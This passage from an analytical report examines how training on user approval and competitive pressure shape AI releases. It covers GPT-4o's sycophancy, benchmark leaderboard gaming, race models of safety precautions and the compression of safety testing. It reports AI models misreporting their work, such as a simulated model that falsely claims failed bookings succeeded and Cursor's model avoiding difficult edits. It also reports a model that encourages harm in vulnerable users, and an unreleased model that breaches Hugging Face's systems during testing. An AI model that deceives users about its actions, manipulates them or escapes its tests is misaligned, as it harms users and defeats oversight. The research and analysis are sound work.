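Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models, which score answers during training, have this bias. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also tested generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they considered more answers, sycophancy rose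 on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

One remedy from the same analysis is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with equal weights, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering answer would stop training from making flattery more common. Such answers are hard to detect reliably, though, because an answer can endorse a claim by leaving out the objections to it. Training may also produce forms of flattery that the detector misses.

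Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because people who hold a false belief are likely to reward a model for sharing it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from a product's users are riskier to train on than ratings from people hired to judge strangers' conversations.

### Code Orange

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider letting volunteers try some models before launch. Its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

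Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. Individual cases also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and some experts say the chatbot's causal role is still uncertain.

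OpenAI's safety researchers had studied heavy use with a team at MIT before the April update. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers proposed reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI added the reminders months later, after learning how severely some users had been affected.

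In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

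That goal gave the people working on ChatGPT a reason to prefer versions that brought users back, which HH had done well. But it was a business target, not a reward signal in training, and OpenAI could also meet it by making ChatGPT faster or more reliable. OpenAI had declared an earlier "code orange" in the spring to deal with the sycophancy, according to Schechner and colleagues, and within about six months it declared another over insufficient growth.

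Altman was more explicit about training in his "code red" memo in December, where he called for "better use of user signals" and gave topping the public voting website as one intended result. According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now get the benefits. One person who had worked on the model said it had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. OpenAI said it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

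Having separate managers for research and product did not prevent any of this, and Model Behavior could object to a release but not stop it.

### How much sycophancy comes from users' preferences?

Training on approval is not the only cause of sycophancy, and recent studies suggest that it may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

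Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when the user simply objected. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more easily than its base model.

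These results are a good reason not to blame users for all sycophancy, since developers also choose the texts and example answers that models learn from. But these results do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of HH. The models were small, and their developers had used open datasets rather than ongoing ratings from users of a popular product. GPT-4o was already sycophantic before April, and OpenAI was explaining why one update made it worse.

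People's bias toward agreeable answers also depends on who is judging and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three datasets of human choices between answers and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the ranking website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled people in five countries to study their values.

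Some of that preference is reasonable, because users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. It is troubling when the user is wrong. When people made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, but it was slightly negative in Community Alignment, where people tended to choose the less agreeable answer. A company can therefore reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and how, without giving up human feedback.

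Replacing users with AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained one small model using scoring instructions that emphasised these values and another using instructions that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher in the first model. In a separate test of 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training. The second result is relevant to ChatGPT because Altman also asked for more personalisation in his December memo.

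*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief about the answer. A company that sets out only to make its chatbot friendlier may thus make it less accurate and less willing to correct people.

### From flattery to manipulation

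Months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user ratings could teach worse habits than flattery. The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models.

In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it, so the model learned to falsely claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

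The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second task vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, because they did not include the users the model had learned to treat differently.

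Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues used no real users and deliberately chose situations in which they expected trouble. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. Real users may also object when they arrive at the airport and discover that a booking was false, but their complaints will not correct the model if the company trains only on ratings they gave beforehand.

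In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the audience chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They told the models to stay truthful, but harmful behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they examined.

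The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training. Training on approval therefore does not always make a model less truthful, and the effect varies with the model and the task. El and Zou also tested one model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time. Training on a simulated audience had made the pitches somewhat more appealing to real people, but also slightly more likely to misdescribe products.

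### The same fault in public rankings

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, lets anyone type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to score and rank the models. A lead of 38 points, for example, means voters are expected to choose the higher-ranked model about 55% of the time. Companies advertise their positions on this ranking, so they have a commercial reason to train for votes even if they have few users.

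*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of their models privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some get lucky with their voters. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. With margins that wide, the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two different versions of another model, both good candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

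Arena replied that the differences between the identical copies' scores were well within the margin of error, and that Singh and colleagues' simulation of larger gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. Arena calculated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in. It said that any company could test privately, subject to capacity, and that it would mark some newly released models' scores as provisional until those models had received 2,000 fresh votes.

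Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing or training a version to suit the people who vote there. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the site's share of a model's fine-tuning examples from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged that test, so the size of the effect on Arena's ranking is uncertain.

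According to The Decoder, the ranking's operators also defended the practice itself, saying it was good to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". This is reasonable if people vote for the answer that serves them better, but the votes on invalid moral claims suggest that they sometimes vote for the more soothing one.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed how far a version made for voters can differ from the product people receive. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version that did very well on the ranking. The ranking's operators then said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which the model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on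 standard tests*, 2025).

The operators next tested the version that anyone could download. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a post that Tech Edition reproduced, a user put it in 32nd place.

Meta said it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta had not pointed out that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks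 (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

### What users caught

Users also exposed HH's sycophancy, with complaints that made it obvious within two days of the full release. OpenAI's offline evaluations had missed it, and it had looked like an improvement in the A/B test. This supports the argument that companies learn things from products that they don't learn in a laboratory. However, OpenAI might have learned the same thing by letting a much smaller group of volunteers talk to HH and reading what they wrote about it.

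The people who complained were using the same product as those whose ratings and return visits had favoured HH. User feedback had led to the error and also revealed it, but the evidence of the error was in written complaints, which took longer to read and could not easily be shown on a dashboard. Cursor had a similar problem when its coding model learned to avoid difficult edits. Its engineers noticed this by watching behaviour that the reward did not measure.

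OpenAI's later models did better in mental health tests. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. The tests didn't cover everyday flattery, but they show that a company under commercial pressure can make a popular chatbot safer, even at the risk of annoying users.

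One can also fairly object to treating everything users like as a temptation. Some people valued GPT-4o's warmth and were upset to lose it, and one told Altman that their bond with the model should count as a success. A company that ignores such people substitutes its own taste for theirs. It can offer a warm chatbot that also tells users when they are wrong, though the experiments on warmth suggest this takes deliberate work.

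### What an A/B test can show about users' interests

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether a new version changes what people do, because the company assigns users to the two versions at random. If users of one version return clearly more often, the model is probably the reason. OpenAI had good reason to believe that HH brought people back more often.

The test counted daily users but could not show why they came back. A person might return because the last answer solved a problem, because it was flattering, or because it was wrong and the work had to be redone. OpenAI has said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

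An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that rate by a fifth, to 0.084%, the company would need about 570,000 users in each group to detect the increase, by the rule of thumb that gave the sample sizes for Cursor's test. It would need only 160,000 in each group to detect a rise from, say, 50% to 50.5% in the share of users who return each day.

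In a test of that smaller size, about 112 people using the old version and 134 using the new one would show signs of illness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would see a clear gain in daily use but no clear evidence of harm. It would have these illness counts only if someone looked for them, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

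Companies can design better tests by keeping the two test groups separate for months, asking people later whether the advice worked, and having experts compare conversations without knowing which version produced them. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, should help with advice that goes wrong quickly. It will help less with the person with the soggy cereal cafe, who may be happy with ChatGPT's encouragement until the money runs out. An expert reading that conversation could object the same day, as the Model Behavior team did with HH.

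## Does pressure to ship weaken testing and caution about release?

OpenAI's Model Behavior team had doubts about HH, but acting on them would have delayed the update, and delay hurts a company with close rivals. Long before ChatGPT, researchers explained why such companies might test too little. AI companies' actions since 2024 partly support that explanation. OpenAI compressed its testing schedule to meet a launch date, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written safety rules that depend on what rivals do. But in 2026 both companies also delayed or restricted some of their strongest models.

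### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

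A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ sets how much teams can differ in ability. When µ is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race.

If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, every team chooses the safety level s = µ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At s = µ/(en), the gain from lowering safety slightly equals the loss. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each race it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds risk to the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n.

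"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams that take fewer safety precautions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. In one version, teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, and differences in capability can affect who wins as much as differences in precautions. If each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If teams consider a rival's win only half as bad as a disaster, two teams take every precaution, while five teams still run a 60% risk.

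The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. A leader that can see its rivals sets its level of precaution at s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so it takes few precautions when the race is close. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is a third, and knowing more about each other raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. AI companies get this information from public benchmarks and each other's releases.

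The model has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can recover from coming second, so these percentages are not forecasts. The reasoning is still useful because every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, yet each cuts its precautions because it expects the others to do the same.

### Why customers and courts may not be enough

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, considered the customers, courts and regulators that the race model leaves out. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, damage its reputation, face lawsuits and bring stricter regulation on itself. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but these risks probably stop them from competing by skipping safety tests.

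AI companies may not bear the full cost of the harm they cause. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the company may not know either. The harm may also fall on people who never used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. And because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, it has little financial reason to care how far the damage from a disaster could exceed that amount.

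Competition further weakens the incentive to test properly. Askell and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which all companies would be better off if they all tested properly, but each expects to fall behind if it does so alone. They also acknowledge that being first may matter less than this assumes, since later entrants to a market often do better. Google has twice recovered from being behind, so a delay of a few months does not necessarily do lasting harm.

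### How long would a company test?

An example shows how these incentives could affect testing time. Suppose that after d weeks of testing, a model has a 0.10 × e^(−d/4) chance of causing $10 billion of harm, where e is about 2.718, and that each week of delay costs the company $100 million.

Without testing, the expected harm is $1 billion. After d weeks of testing it is $1 billion × e^(−d/4), and further testing reduces it at a rate of $250 million × e^(−d/4) a week. A company that bears all the harm should test until that rate falls to $100 million a week, the cost of delay. This happens when e^(−d/4) = 0.4, so d = 4 × ln 2.5 ≈ 3.7 weeks.

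A company that bears only half the harm stops testing after 0.9 weeks, when $125 million × e^(−d/4) equals $100 million. If rivalry also doubles the cost of delay, testing costs this company more than it saves from the first day.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Cost of a week's delay | Weeks of testing | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100 million | 3.7 | 4% |
| Half | $100 million | 0.9 | 8% |
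| Half | $200 million | 0 | 10% |

Rivalry can greatly shorten testing even at a company that bears all the harm. If each week of delay costs the company $200 million, it also stops testing after 0.9 weeks.

The example counts reputation and liability only as part of the share of harm that the company bears. An accident that drives away customers could cost the company more than the harm it causes, which would justify longer testing. Liability also raises the company's share, up to the amount it can pay.

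Wishful thinking can shorten testing as much as competition does, because nobody at a real company knows these numbers. People who want to launch may honestly believe that the risk before testing is 2% when it is 10%. A company that believed the 2% figure would not test, even if it bore all the harm and had no rivals, because the first week of testing would reduce its expected losses by less than $50 million.

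Finally, the example assumes that a model can do no harm before its release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer test is not necessarily safer if the model can escape from it.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in one week before launching the model in May 2024. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the newspaper's three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

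A representative of the team that ran the tests gave a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be short, and had agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time for its pre-release review of the evidence.

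The representative said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. It promised to allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was sensible because OpenAI could still have launched something on the chosen day if the test results had been bad. It would have helped less if the results had been ambiguous and needed another week of work. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the report does not describe any danger that the tests missed. The launch date clearly affected how OpenAI tested the model, but there is no sign that it changed the outcome.

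Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Eight people who had worked on the tests said testing would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

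Finding out what a determined person could get a model to do takes much longer than running a fixed set of questions. To test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, testers may need to collect specialist data, train a version of the model on it and hire experts to judge the results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a result for a specially trained GPT-4o, but none for newer models.

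Testers also often worked on checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The GPT-4o update later that month gives some reason for caution about that reply, since a few changes in post-training noticeably changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI attributed part of the time saved to automation, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true. If tests worked twice as fast in the example above, a company that bore all the harm would test for 3.2 weeks instead of 3.7, and the remaining risk would fall from 4% to 2%, so the number of days is only a rough guide to how good the testing was. The report that OpenAI had not repeated its specialist tests on newer models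 is more worrying, because automation does not explain that.

Even a deadline set by a safety policy can weaken testing. Anthropic's original policy required new evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round in 2024 three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out what the model could do. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best. Anthropic considered the risk from these shortcomings minimal, but it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

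### System cards and test results

In 2025, several companies published safety results only after releasing a model, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

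A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, because a company may finish testing before it finishes writing. But it does prevent outsiders from pointing out weak tests before people start using the model. OpenAI's reason for skipping a card is plausible for catastrophic risks, which a less capable model is unlikely to increase. It is less convincing for problems such as sycophancy, which can get worse without any gain in capability.

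Anthropic now publishes system cards with new models and, less often, Risk Reports that cover all its models and activities. It explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants the Risk Reports to be more thorough. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that its writers don't have to add last-minute changes. This protects the longer analysis from launch deadlines, but people may already be using a new model by the time a full Risk Report covers it.

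Time is no longer the only limit on testing. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". An extra week of testing may not settle this kind of question, and the more a result depends on judgement, the more it matters whether the people judging it want to launch.

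OpenAI also found gaps in its checks during 2026. Before August, it did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It then extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In November, it gave four outside groups access to a secure environment on its premises, under the terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

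### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework divided safety experts.

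The framework was still the basis of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), though by August the company was rewriting it. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, but for the other conditions they have to rely largely on the company's judgement.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if a model became too capable for its safety measures, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In its policy, Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will be unable to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

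The July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
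| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay if Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The race model predicts the fewest precautions in that situation, which is quite likely because the leading companies have often overtaken each other. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

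OpenAI's rules start strict and can be relaxed after a rival's release, while Anthropic's strictest promises apply only if it is ahead or its rivals are careful. Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures in its 2025 framework may also depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. If several companies have such rules, one careless competitor could lead all of them to take fewer precautions.

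*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. An honest conditional promise has some advantages over an absolute one that a company will break under pressure. But a firm promise can reassure rivals that they could slow down without losing to the company that made it, and Anthropic's changes removed some of that reassurance.

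### Models that companies held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give software companies time to prepare before similar abilities became common (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business also offered the model to approved organisations, giving priority to companies the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

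Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview, it released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for anyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations only. Anthropic describes the September versions of Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model, while Mythos has looser restrictions.

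This restriction on a valuable model is good evidence that a company under commercial pressure can choose caution. But it was easier than cancelling a release, because Anthropic could block the most dangerous uses and still sell the model for everything else. The choice would be much harder if a dangerous ability were also the one most customers wanted.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI admitted that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

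Both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach prompted these decisions. A company may find it easier to stop after an embarrassing incident, when continuing could drive away customers or bring in regulators. Askell and colleagues argued that such consequences give a company a commercial reason to be careful. But OpenAI tightened its controls only after the breach, in which it let a model it was testing get into someone else's systems.

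*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so the pause risked disappointing new shareholders. But its models were among the strongest available, and in the race model a team with a larger lead can take more precautions. Anthropic's behaviour when it is behind would be a harder test of whether pressure to ship weakens its caution.

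Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many described internal models at the two companies that were far more powerful than the public ones. The companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

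These accounts support both sides. The companies had held the models back, but people who worked there did not trust them to keep doing so. A company that holds back a release can also still use the model itself. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow more security work.

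By the autumn, OpenAI wanted some checks before training rather than before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Is gradual release safer?

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is a safety measure. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and governments time to adapt, and lets developers learn from mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. A company that kept its work secret for years and then released something far more powerful would give everyone much less time to adapt.

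Real use can also reveal rare faults. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 will probably not appear in a trial with 1,000 people. It should harm about ten people in a preview with a million users, and the company can then fix it before it harms 10,000 in a service with a billion. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made a similar point in 2023, saying that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab".

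*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this approach and argues that companies should fully test products and make them safe before releasing them. The ten people in the preview may not have agreed to take part in an experiment. Askell and colleagues also warned that a "wait and see" strategy leaves the public exposed, especially if the harm is irreversible or catastrophic. For example, if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the company can't undo the damage by withdrawing the model.

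Gradual release works best when faults are visible and reversible and each new model is only a little more capable than the last. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was visible and reversible, but OpenAI had released the update to everyone at once.

Companies can also release a model gradually by limiting who gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Cybersecurity defenders got it before the public, and Anthropic could learn from a small group of users it knew. The case for early release seems stronger when access is limited this way than when everybody gets the model.

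If companies keep their best models internal for long, the public and governments lose the chance to adapt in small steps, and the next release could be a large jump. But a company that keeps releasing models to avoid that jump also shows rivals how far ahead it is, which increases the danger in the race model. These arguments don't settle how quickly a company should release a particular model, but they suggest that it should have to explain what it expects to learn from an early release and how it will limit the harm in the meantime.

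### Delays for safety and delays for performance

A delayed release is evidence of caution only if safety was the reason. Google delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months in 2026 after weak test results. Releasing a disappointing model would have embarrassed the company, so commercial pressure gave it a reason to wait even without any special concern for safety.

A company can also delay the same model for different reasons. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. In June Altman said researchers had made an unexpected discovery that would be worth the wait, and in July he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The second delay made particular sense because OpenAI could not take the model back once people had copies.

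Holding back a model is stronger evidence of caution if the company names a danger and a threshold in advance and says what it has to change before release. OpenAI did much of this with Astra. The evidence is also stronger when the model performs well, as Mythos and Astra both did, because the company gives up more by waiting. Even so, outsiders can't rule out other motives, since a company short of computing power might also prefer to start with a small group of customers.

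### Is integration to blame?

Most of this pressure would exist without combined research and product teams. OpenAI's top executives agreed to the GPT-4o schedule, and they would be responsible for both research and revenue however the teams were organised. The safety clauses refer to rivals, not internal targets. In 2025 Google, which had merged its Gemini app team with its researchers, published a model card late, and OpenAI, which had a separate product organisation, published none for GPT-4.1. These are only two cases, but they don't suggest that separate teams prevent the problem.

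Integration can still increase the pressure on the people who decide when to stop testing. In the testing-time example, a company that bears all the harm from an accident should test for 3.7 weeks. A manager who answers for the whole cost of a delay but would get only half the blame for an accident has the same incentives as a company that bears half the harm, and would stop after 0.9 weeks. Shared targets can have this effect even if the company's leaders want longer tests.

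Integration can also leave less time for tests by making releases more frequent. Cursor's five-hour training cycle leaves time for automatic checks, but not for a team of experts to spend a week on each checkpoint. A company could save its slower tests for larger changes, but it would then need a reliable way to notice when many small updates had added up to a large change.

Separation also has disadvantages for safety. A former employee told Obsolete, a publication about AI, that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Researchers who work closely with a product team may fix a dangerous fault sooner, and they can do so without being responsible for the launch date.

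## Who tests the model, and to whom do they answer?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Google both moved staff who test models for dangers, but in opposite directions. OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research. Google took a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, which builds its models, and put it in the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Both companies said the change would improve their safety work.

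Safety staff have to be close enough to the developers to know what could go wrong, and independent enough to object when a launch should wait. This is hard to arrange because those with the best information usually work for the people who want to launch.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

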